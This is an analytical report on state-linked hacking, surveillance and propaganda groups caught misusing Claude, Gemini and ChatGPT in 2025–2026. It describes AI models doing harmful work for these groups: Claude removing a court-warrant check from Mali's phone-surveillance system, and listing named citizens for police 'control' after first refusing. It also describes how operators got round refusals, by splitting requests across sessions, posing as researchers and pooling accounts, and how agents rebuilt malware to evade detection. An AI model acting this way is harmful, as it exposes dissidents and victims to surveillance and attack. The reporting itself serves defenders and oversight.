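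Klein described the campaign more cautiously than Anthropic's headline claims did. He told CyberScoop that it was the most autonomous misuse the company had seen, but that a human operator was still necessary, and "that's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) similarly calls the operation "partially autonomous" in its headline.

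### The missing technical evidence

Security companies that expose a hacking group usually publish indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as server addresses, domain names and the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Anthropic published none, and this omission drew the most criticism.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques in Anthropic's report were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that the report contained no intelligence a defender could act on. An offensive security specialist who goes by djnn wrote that the report "smells like bullshit" because it omitted what tools the attackers had used, what they had taken and how a security team could recognise an AI agent in its network. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* includes djnn's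 criticism and a complaint from Kostas T, a consultant who scored the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The researcher Daniel Card called it "marketing guff", according to BleepingComputer, which asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

Some of the distrust predated the report. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, had claimed that one of its models could find complex security flaws in source code. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that in Clinton's example the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix. The Stack also compared the report with one that did include indicators, the security firm Volexity's October account of UTA0388, the Chinese group that had used ChatGPT for phishing.

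Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. Graham later told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the recipients included other leading AI companies. Private sharing may well have helped the recipients, but it did not help hospitals or small manufacturers without such agreements, and it left independent researchers unable to check Anthropic's account.

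Anthropic may have had a good reason for withholding the details. Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, thought the attackers were watching how Anthropic had detected them to do better next time. But Anthropic did not offer this explanation, and it would not explain withholding everything. After the bans, Anthropic could have published some of the network addresses the group used to disguise its traffic without revealing how the detection worked.

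Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had invested heavily in open models, so it also had an interest in the argument. A company can have a commercial reason to publicise a real attack.

The tools were ordinary, as critics objected, and Anthropic does not dispute this. It reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. But Anthropic concludes that a group no longer needs special tools to run a large operation. Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter who testified alongside Graham, agreed that the orchestration was a meaningful change even if the techniques were familiar. For defenders, both sides can be right, because a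 familiar technique is easier to detect but harder to keep up with when someone uses it on 30 targets at once.

### Was it the Chinese state?

The full report asserts that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored but gives almost no evidence for this. A commentary in SC Media noted that Anthropic had not disclosed its method and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the finding. It added that this did not make the attribution wrong.

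Graham and Klein later gave some of the grounds for the attribution. The strongest was probably technical. Klein cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and Graham pointed to the network the group had used to hide its traffic. The targets also matched what Anthropic would expect China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, to want. The operators worked roughly from nine to six, stopped for lunch and took weekends off. Klein said there was more evidence he could not disclose.

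If the infrastructure overlaps are as close as Klein suggested, high confidence is reasonable, but outsiders can't judge them because Anthropic has not published them. The working hours and targets are only supporting evidence, since many intelligence services would be interested in technology companies and government agencies.

Members of Congress went further than the evidence. Magaziner called the campaign the first known AI-powered cyberattack by the Chinese government "against our country". Anthropic had said only that the targets were in several countries, and Graham's written statement said the targeted systems belonged to "foreign governments and global companies". Some of the companies may have been American, but Anthropic has not said so.

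In its September 2026 report, Anthropic called the operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is weaker than the "high confidence" it expressed in 2025. This may only be looser wording, because the report uses "suspected" for state-sponsored groups in general.

Anthropic has since reported that the group's way of working has spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. It notes that anyone can download programs, such as PentAGI, that do much of what GTG-1002's framework did. This supports Anthropic's November 2025 prediction that less experienced groups would soon be able to run such attacks, and makes the campaign's scale weaker evidence that a state was responsible.

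### A quick catch or a late one?

The facts fit two readings of the case. In one, a well-funded state group took trouble to hide, and Anthropic's software still caught it within weeks. In the other, a conspicuous operation ran on an American company's servers until its traffic exposed it, by which time it had already broken into several organisations. The readings differ mainly on how careful the group was and what the detection prevented.

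The group carefully disguised the origin of its traffic and divided its work among many accounts, which takes money and planning. But it also attacked about 30 targets at a pace no human team could match, and it kept Chinese office hours. It may have accepted a risk of detection in exchange for speed, especially if it expected to lose only some accounts. One person could do the work of ten only by letting many instances of Claude run quickly on many targets. A slower campaign against two or three organisations might have escaped notice, but the group would have gained much less from the automation.

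Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested another explanation, that Beijing was sending Washington a message. She found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a major American model when they had private ones of their own, since Anthropic was far more likely to notice them than anyone running an open-source model. "So they did want to be seen," she told CyberScoop. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked less seriously why China's hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI.

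Graham answered that the group probably chose Claude because it could write code and work as an agent. This is the simpler explanation, though it flatters Anthropic. A group that wanted publicity had little reason to build a network to hide its traffic, and it could not have been sure that Anthropic would publish the case. Saade's point about the choice of model is still useful, because a Chinese group with a good enough model of its own would have avoided Anthropic's monitoring entirely.

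How much harm the detection prevented is less clear. The group failed to breach most of its targets. An SC Media commentary put its success rate at roughly 10 to 17 per cent and suggested that either the targets' defences had worked or the AI-driven approach had serious limits. Anthropic may also have interrupted attacks that would have succeeded later. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart without knowing how many of the failed attempts had already ended when the bans began, which Anthropic has not published.

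## Which state hackers were caught using AI models in 2026?

In 2026, Anthropic and Google reported that about a dozen hacking groups with known or suspected links to governments had used their models. The evidence for these links is much stronger for some groups than for others. Two groups in Anthropic's September report carried out the largest thefts. One of them, a Russian-speaking espionage operation called GTG-20006, took hundreds of gigabytes of data.

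### GTG-20006

Anthropic tentatively links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, which American and British agencies identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service and blame for the SolarWinds intrusions of 2020. In those intrusions, a tampered software update opened the networks of several US government departments. If the link is right, GTG-20006 is among the most skilled groups an AI company has publicly caught. Anthropic identifies one operator by the online handle "JackPoterz" and does not say how many others there were.

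The operators focused mainly on Ukraine and military drones. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in their plans, reconnaissance and live attacks, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a few in the Middle East, North Africa and Asia. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count may include some that appeared only in a plan. The operators also scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies, so the count apparently excludes some organisations they scanned.

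Anthropic gives a much fuller list of thefts than it did for the Claude Code campaign of 2025:

| Victims | What the operators obtained |
|---|---|
| At least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body | Email records from cloud accounts |
| At least two makers of drone components | Entire mailboxes |
| The developer of a drone vision system | A complete software development kit |
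| A North African government technology authority | More than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on more than half a million companies |
| Guests at hotels served by at least three Wi-Fi suppliers | Internet traffic, device identifiers and network addresses |
| WhatsApp users | Conversations in Russian and Ukrainian |
| Customers of camera-streaming services | Access to live camera feeds |

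The operators paid particular attention to the drone material. They spent several days taking the vision software apart, and worked out its design, parts list, suppliers and details of a product the company had not yet announced. The list of suppliers could be as useful to Russia as the software, because it shows which other companies the product depends on. The North African theft fits less well with an interest in the war. Intelligence services collect identity records, but criminals also sell them.

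The operators used Claude at every stage, from researching targets, registering web domains and setting up servers to sending phishing emails and watching for victims who had fallen for them. They got into email accounts mainly by abusing a genuine sign-in procedure, in which a person approves a login on one device by typing a short code into another. A victim who typed in the operators' code let them into the account. The operators then registered their own devices with the victim's organisation to keep their access.

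Claude also ran some of the commands on victims' systems and moved through their networks under the operators' direction. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen login tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage unsupervised. People still chose each target, and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the AI agents' written instructions.

### Malware that the agents rebuilt

Security products recognise much malware by its signature, a pattern that analysts extract from a known sample. Hackers have traditionally had to rewrite a tool once defenders had its signature, which takes time and money. The operators of GTG-20006 gave that job to AI agents, which checked whether security products were flagging the group's malware, then changed and rebuilt any that was flagged until it no longer was. The agents then placed the new version on disposable servers for the next attack. Some of the group's other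 programs stopped a victim's computer from receiving new signatures.

Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because an attacker can now get around a new signature faster than defenders can write and distribute it. The qualification is needed, since Anthropic's account of the case doesn't include how often the agents rebuilt a tool or how long the new versions went unnoticed. Defenders can also catch intruders without signatures, because new malware code doesn't hide a login from an unfamiliar device or a change to a hotel's network settings.

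### The overlap with CaptiveCrunch

An outsider could see part of GTG-20006's work, the hotel operation, without access to Claude's logs. The operators used stolen administrator passwords at the Wi-Fi suppliers to change the records that direct guests' devices to websites. This sent guests' traffic to the operators' servers, which could offer malware for Windows, Android or Apple devices. By combining data taken from the devices with hotel guest records, the operators could identify people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

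In July 2026, Microsoft's threat-intelligence team published a report on this way of stealing data and delivering malware, which it named CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic notes in one sentence that the methods overlap, but this does not establish that Microsoft had identified the same people or that either company had helped the other.

Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to GTG-20006, and the answer matters for judging how well its monitoring works. If Anthropic found GTG-20006 from its own logs, it caught what may be a leading intelligence service without help. If the investigation began with Microsoft's findings, the case resembles OpenAI's seven hacking cases of 2024 and 2025.

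The report gives no start date or ban date for the case. The group must have lost access between December 2025 and August 2026, the period the report covers. The amount of work suggests that the group had access for weeks at least, since it built and maintained a large toolkit, broke into organisations on several continents and spent days on the drone software alone. The operation may well have lasted longer than the Claude Code campaign.

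The operators were careful to hide from their victims. For example, when they took over a WhatsApp account, they turned off read receipts so the owner would not notice someone else reading the messages. But they ran much of their planning, toolmaking and data processing through Anthropic, an American company, which allowed it to reconstruct the operation in detail.

Anthropic published indicators of compromise for GTG-20006, which it had not done for the Claude Code campaign.

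### GTG-10007 and the students in Changsha

Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates studying computing and communications engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin, for a job in offensive hacking.

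The group targeted about fifty organisations, including schools, retailers, energy companies, banks, healthcare providers and government agencies. Anthropic describes three successful intrusions. The group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company. It reached a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them. It took names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

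The most unusual part of the operation was its search for zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. The group had Claude take apart the software of firewalls and similar devices, suggest where a flaw might be, write code to exploit it and test that code on a copy in the group's own lab. If a test failed, the agents revised the code and tried again, even while the operators were away.

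One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. AI models can easily report flaws that don't exist, but the operators confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, of the kind that companies install to detect intruders. They also had working exploits for several families of network devices and tried to break into such devices at government organisations around the world.

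CyberScoop attributes the exploit work to "two Chinese undergraduates", but Anthropic says only that two of the operators were students. The case is weak evidence of what beginners can do with AI, because at least one student had enough training to apply for a professional hacking job.

The group may have worked for the Chinese state, but Anthropic names no agency or client and gives no confidence grade for a state link. The best evidence for a link is what the group collected. It surveyed government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, and it ran thirteen AI agents on a schedule to download public material on subjects of interest to a state, such as military doctrine and US government contract notices. Another program summarised and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report and sent it to a distribution portal. The portal suggests that the group had readers,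 and the most likely reader of such a digest is a government.

The choice of victims is evidence against state sponsorship. Anthropic says the operators' hands-on attacks all targeted victims in China, and their automated scans covered more than a dozen Chinese companies. A foreign-intelligence service would have little reason to break into a Chinese retailer. The records from Southeast Asia don't fit this pattern easily, unless the group obtained them through an automated workflow. The operators may have been practising for jobs in the security industry, collecting exploits to sell, or doing some contract work for the state alongside their own projects. The last explanation fits both kinds of evidence best, but Anthropic has published nothing to confirm it.

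Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. The group still has the exploits it finished before the ban.

### Two Iranian groups

Anthropic's report also describes two groups of Iranian hackers who used Claude mainly to prepare for attacks. It reports no stolen data in either case.

The first, GTG-30004, already had a list of people it was interested in. With Claude's help, it built a program that searched public sources and filled in details about hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, including people inside and outside the Israeli government. The group also looked at Jewish organisations abroad. In separate Persian-language sessions, it modified a freely available program that extracts passwords from a Windows computer's memory. It added meaningless code and changed names throughout the code, probably to make the program harder for security analysts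 to recognise.

The second group, GTG-30006, targeted people inside Iran. It built web pages disguised as censorship circumvention tools or a Persian-language news outlet, and designed them to deliver malware only to visitors with Iranian network addresses, so an investigator abroad would have seen nothing harmful. The malware recorded keystrokes while the victim was using Telegram, took screenshots, copied saved browser passwords and logged the serial numbers of connected USB drives. The group also designed tools to copy the contents of Microsoft 365 mailboxes while imitating ordinary Outlook traffic.

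GTG-30006 spread its work across 16 separate organisations on Claude, each with a single user and free accounts, which leave no payment record. Anthropic treats it as a different case from the two Iranian surveillance units that also had 16 accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious direct requests, but refused less consistently when the group split the work into harmless-looking pieces across later, shorter sessions. Korean-language operators had divided their work on ChatGPT in much the same way a year earlier.

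According to Anthropic, GTG-30006 used Claude to build and test its tools, not to run live attacks. This does not establish what the tools did elsewhere. One fragment was written to destroy a named Windows user's browser data, so the group seems to have had at least one real victim in mind.

Anthropic calls GTG-30004 "Iran-nexus" and GTG-30006 Iranian, but does not link either to a government agency. Their targets suggest a state customer, because criminals have little to gain from compiling profiles of Israeli officials or spying on Iranians who want uncensored news. This inference is based on the targets alone.

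### State hackers on Gemini

Google reports on more groups than Anthropic but gives less detail about each. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings in the February, May, September and November editions of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The February edition covers the last three months of 2025. In the table, UNC marks a cluster of activity that Google has not yet assigned to an established group.

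| Group | Country | Hosted model | Use of AI | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT31 | China | Gemini | Planning tests of the defences of particular US targets | February |
| UNC795 | China | Gemini | Research, and writing and fixing code for intrusions | February |
| Temp.HEX | China | Gemini and other AI tools | Profiling people in Pakistan and separatist organisations elsewhere | February |
| Probably APT41 | China | Gemini | Developing hacking tools and translating code | February |
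| APT42 | Iran | Gemini | Researching targets, inventing personas and debugging malware | February |
| UNC2970 | North Korea | Gemini | Profiling defence and security companies for fake recruitment approaches | February |
| UNC2814 | China or North Korea | Gemini | Looking for flaws in routers and file-transfer software | May |
| APT27 | China | Gemini | Building software to run a network that hides an attacker's location | May |
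| UNC5673 | China | Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts | Pooling accounts to get cheaper access that is harder to trace | May |
| APT45 | North Korea | Not named | Analysing known flaws and checking exploits with thousands of prompts | May |
| Unnamed, linked to Russia | Russia | Not named | Filling malware used against Ukraine with decoy code | May |

Google caught the six groups in the February rows using Gemini and says it disabled the "assets" associated with each. It doesn't define "assets", but the word presumably covers accounts and projects on its cloud service. In May it said it generally disables malicious accounts, but didn't say what it had done about each group.

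According to the February edition, the groups' activity set off Gemini's safety responses, and Google then took wider action against their campaigns "based on their operational security failures". This is unusually direct evidence that carelessness helped expose state hackers, but Google does not say what the failures were or which groups made them.

Some of the groups tried to disguise their purpose. APT31 told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out HexStrike, a program that connects a language model to hacking tools. UNC795 was less discreet and asked Gemini for help with its code several days a week. Gemini repeatedly refused to produce the prohibited parts, but the group evidently kept using it.

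Google reports no thefts from these uses of Gemini, but it did see attacks that followed from them. Temp.HEX used Gemini to research people in Pakistan and soon afterwards included similar targets there in a campaign. An unattributed group, UNC6418, used Gemini to look for email addresses and then sent phishing messages to all of them in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Google disabled the group's assets, but this did not prevent the phishing messages.

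The May edition shows how state hackers try to reduce the effect of bans. UNC5673 used software that pools accounts at several AI companies, so each company sees only part of the group's requests, under accounts that may have several users. Google Threat Intelligence Group says UNC5673 overlaps considerably with Temp.HEX. If they are the same people, the action Google reported in February did not keep them off Gemini, and a count of groups by name would include them twice. Another China-linked group, UNC6201, tried to use a script that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them.

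Analysts recognised a language model's work in the code of the Russian-linked malware in the table, so Google did not need Gemini's logs to find it. One program checked 32 times whether the computer's clock was on daylight saving time, which served no purpose except to make the code look harmless. Another contained comments explaining that certain blocks were not used. In such cases the model may have been Gemini, a competitor's product or an open-weight model on the hackers' own machine, and Google doesn't say which.

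### Google's reports of September and November

Google Threat Intelligence Group published its third edition of the year on 8 September. According to SecurityBrief, a China-linked espionage group had tried to use Gemini to design a program that would examine a target's network, decide what to do next and carry out the first steps of a break-in. A second Chinese group, which Cybersecurity Dive says has a history of attacking governments, had used AI development tools to help build an automated system for breaking into networks and working inside them. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That assumption is sensible for defenders, but it doesn't show how many such hackers Google had found.

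The edition that Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 16 November covers the third quarter of 2026 and describes suspected China-linked groups that used language models to survey networks, research targets and develop attacks. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, a summary of the findings, does not say which models the groups used. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) adds that suspected Chinese spy groups were testing open-source programs that automate break-ins. Artex, the subject of an FBI alert in November, is one such program. One Chinese group was building its own, probably for espionage.

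These programs often need a language model, which can be hosted or run by the hackers themselves. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that one of them, CAIRN, was used in intrusions against American aerospace targets. Google judged that such programs currently sacrifice stealth for speed and leave recognisable traces in network traffic. A victim or a security company can therefore notice them even if the AI provider does not.

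Google found exploit_agent, the most autonomous program in the November edition, on a test server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The program compared popular web software before and after each security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked sites that had not yet installed it. It could use both leading commercial models and local ones. Its configuration file contained a comment in Russian, and its targets appeared to be French media, entertainment and education websites, but this evidence does not establish that its operator was a state hacker.

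The November edition also includes a North Korean group, which Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, that attacked cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, the group changed a settings file on victims' computers so that the victims' own copies of Claude Code downloaded a backdoor whenever they started. The accounts belonged to the victims, so Anthropic would have had no hostile customer to ban.

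Security companies, without help from AI providers, also find state-linked hackers who use AI. Lawfare describes SilkParasite, a group that used AI to support its spying on governments in Central Asia. The security firm Bitdefender links the group to China with medium confidence and identified it from seven malware families, five of them previously undocumented.

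## Who else working for governments has been caught?

Most of the state-linked operators in the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 were police analysts, editors, military researchers and contractors rather than hackers. They used the models much as other office workers do, to summarise, translate, draft and write code. But some of the work was dangerous. One operator was trying to recruit informants in Syria, and another built software that ranked military targets in Taiwan.

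### Security offices in China and Iran

Anthropic labels as GTG-14021 three accounts that it ties to local police and state security bodies in China. All three were used for "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. The company believes a municipal cyber police unit was behind the first account, but it gives no confidence grade for any of the three attributions.

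The police unit used Claude Code to collect posts through a web browser, query a government surveillance database and send supervisors a daily report on politically sensitive incidents. It also followed "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", an X account on which the dissident Li Ying reposts protest footage and censored news from inside China. OpenAI has exposed two other Chinese operations that targeted him.

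The second user studied or possibly taught at a police academy, as Anthropic also calls the person "a police academic". Claude refused to write a weekly stability report for this user. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control" and sorted them by what the police should do. These actions included stopping a person from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for a coercive interview, and monitoring their movements and messages. Anthropic doesn't say whether the police acted on the guidance.

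The third user, a local state security bureau, had Claude write daily briefings on overseas dissidents and human rights groups in an official format. It also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers these requests the most serious part of the case because they look like scouting before an operation. The bureau may have wanted the details only for its briefings, but its interest in where exiles would gather is worrying either way.

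The bureau wrote a manual for its method, including a prompt that tells Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the Chinese state. The manual suggests that at least one Chinese institution has adopted AI, which OpenAI's October 2025 cases had not shown. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards performed unevenly in these cases, and that in one of them Claude complied over many sessions without intervention.

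The religious-affairs operation, GTG-14020, involved similar office work. Its files on religious figures followed templates, with headings for a person's activities connected with China, their scandals and their "grab handles", a term from the United Front Work Department for leverage that officials could use against someone. The department is the party body that courts or pressures groups outside the party. The operators also collected floor plans and pictures of religious buildings. Some of their targets were private citizens, including an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

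Anthropic believes the accounts were linked to an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government. One user told Claude they were an information security officer for the state. In its overview of surveillance cases, Anthropic says the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. In its fuller report on the case, Anthropic describes one operator running four lines of work, but doesn't explain where the monthly figure comes from or mention any refusals.

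Anthropic has better evidence for the two Iranian units it calls GTG-34007, which it links with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One had seven departments, as well as offices across Iran's provinces, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other, in the city of Qom, relied on Claude to develop its software. This included a Firefox extension that looked like a tool for finding prayer times but collected the identities of social media users, a fake national-ID page for phishing, and a program that tried to identify the people behind messaging accounts.

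Both units worked on Arman, a central system for managing surveillance cases. Each person's file held their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but it did much of the programming that made profiling easier. The harm from fixing a browser extension or improving a database screen depends on whose database it is, but the request can look like any other programming job.

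### Contractors

The operator in GTG-14010 approached Uyghurs in Syria. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in western China, and some who had fought in Syria had recently joined the new Syrian army. China regards their units as terrorist groups. The operator offered to pay people who might have access to these units for reports on them.

The operator used separate software to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into profiles and identified people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator was especially interested in anyone with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic notes that only someone who could call on China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage.

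The operator did not speak Arabic. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an Arabic-speaking consultant who checked whether the deception was convincing. Claude declined to help with covert interrogation or to create fake personas in bulk. Anthropic does not say whether anyone agreed to become an informant.

Anthropic judged, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor. This is plausible because the same user drafted bids and brochures to sell surveillance products to government bureaus, which a security officer would have little reason to do. But a contractor would not normally be able to threaten a target's family, so the operator probably worked closely with officials.

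One contractor used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, Mali's telephone surveillance system. Anthropic thinks the contractor was probably an independent consultant in Bamako, the capital, working with the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer that a secret meeting has taken place.

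Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the component that writes an intelligence file on any phone number. Anthropic does not mention any refusal in the case. It does not name anyone the service tracked with the platform, but notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services abducting journalists and opposition figures. The installed system runs on a local model, so the ban did not stop it.

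In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf by political leaning. It connects the account with S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a company that sells surveillance products. Anthropic found no government customer, but the account's reports were in formal Arabic and looked like government documents, so it thinks the customers were probably in the Gulf. The product was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people.

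Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web. The targets in the Chinese and Iranian cases were indeed people those governments had long pursued. His claim fits Mali less well, because Lakana 360 collects data on nearly everyone with a phone.

### Chinese propaganda

In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 this user had asked for help with a plan for an influence operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia and later became prime minister. The plan included posting negative comments about her and sending Japanese politicians complaints from invented foreign residents.

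ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, but the operators went ahead anyway. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on X, the art site Pixiv and Blogspot, alongside memes that its models did not appear to have made. The campaign had very little reach. Its YouTube videos had at most four views each, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

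ChatGPT did edit the user's other reports, which describe a much larger effort called "cyber special operations". One report claimed that 300 people worked on it in the user's province alone. Others listed more than 100 tactics and said that teams had tried locally run models, including the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this. The reports were probably written for superiors, so their author had a reason to exaggerate. But one recorded poor results, which makes it more believable. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 (less than 0.3 per cent) got over 300 shares or comments.

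Counts of shares and views don't measure the harm to the people the operators harassed. According to the user, operators spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. Voice of America reported on the same false story in 2023. The user also described operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements were illegal. OpenAI could not check these kinds of claims, but the conduct described resembles what American prosecutors charged Chinese police officers with in 2023.

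In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two more groups of accounts that probably came from China. The first, "Data Center Bandwagon", was probably run by a social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. The team posed as Americans and argued that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills, often linking to genuine news stories. ChatGPT refused their request for insults aimed at Li Ying.

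The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments attacking American trade and technology policy. Its users asked about protests, petitioners and traffic enforcement in the language of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. When they asked for a system to monitor "key persons" on social media, ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing the data but none on how to collect it.

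OpenAI had a stake in these campaigns because it depends on data centres, and because the second group's wider network had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. But it did not exaggerate their effect. It found no evidence that either campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts, and acknowledged that concerns about energy prices were already widespread. It could not say why the operators had used an American model to attack American AI.

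### Propaganda from Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates

Two of the Russian operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 may have had no state sponsor. The first, "Fish Food", was linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Its users had ChatGPT write posts for Rybar's own channels and comments that were posted by accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. One user also asked ChatGPT to edit plans for covert political campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out the plans. It does not mention ChatGPT refusing any requests or call the operation state-run.

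OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the second. Users who "very likely originated in Russia" were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 had first been published elsewhere. An article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist.

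The institute's operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian speakers, but one article on the website called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. ChatGPT wrote social media posts for the institute, but not the articles or the index. OpenAI names no sponsor. It found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia.

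Anthropic's Russian cases have much clearer links to the state. In GTG-24015, four accounts belonged to people producing material for Russian state media. One user was a former editor-in-chief of the Moldovan service of Sputnik, a state news agency. This user's stories appeared on Sputnik's Telegram channel and in the state agency RIA Novosti, and the user spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Another user, an employee of a state-owned outlet, wrote captions and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts, and at least one of these went on air.

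Anthropic has high confidence that the four shared this work with state-owned or state-funded media. It matched some of Claude's text word for word to published items, which is stronger evidence than similar themes. In an example that seems to come from this case, Claude flagged claims as unverified and the user told it to drop the warnings. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' output involved Claude.

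The three Iranian operations in GTG-34001 mostly involved planning for state propaganda institutions. Claude helped write doctrine manuals, a nine-part programme for influence abroad and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. One institution ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh, or Catapult, where dozens of activists rewrote the security services' public statements in the voices of invented people. The institution paid to promote the results on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Another institution spread false claims during the 2026 war with the United States and Israel and attributed them to American research institutes such as RAND and Brookings. Anthropic mentions no refusals in these cases.

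In the Emirati operation, GTG-84002, one person ran a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and against critics of the United Arab Emirates' conduct in Sudan. Anthropic links the campaign with high confidence to Emirati government officials, and a file of standing instructions named senior officials as the intended readers. The user managed about 300 fake social media accounts, compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, and set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one.

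The same person used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the Emirates. Anthropic has given conflicting accounts of what followed. In its list of trends, it includes ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", apparently from this operation. In its description of the case, it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The second statement is safer to rely on because it is more specific.

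The table compares these operations and the Russian one in the Central African Republic. The last column gives the company's rating on the six-point Breakout Scale.

| Operation | Country of origin | Who the company thinks was behind it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber special operations | China | A user linked to someone associated with law enforcement | Not rated; the posts that OpenAI found had few views |
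| Data Center Bandwagon | China | Probably a private firm with provincial government clients | Not rated separately; no meaningful breakout |
| Tech and Tariffs | China | Aligned with the party's interests; institution unknown | 1 |
| Fish Food | Russia | Linked to Rybar; not described as state-run | 3, top end |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | No sponsor named | 3, lower end |
| GTG-24015 | Russia | Staff and contractors producing for state media | Not rated |
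| GTG-04001, Central African Republic | Russia | State-directed | 4 |
| GTG-34001 | Iran | People working in or for three state institutions | 3 |
| GTG-84002 | United Arab Emirates | Linked to government officials, with high confidence | 3 |

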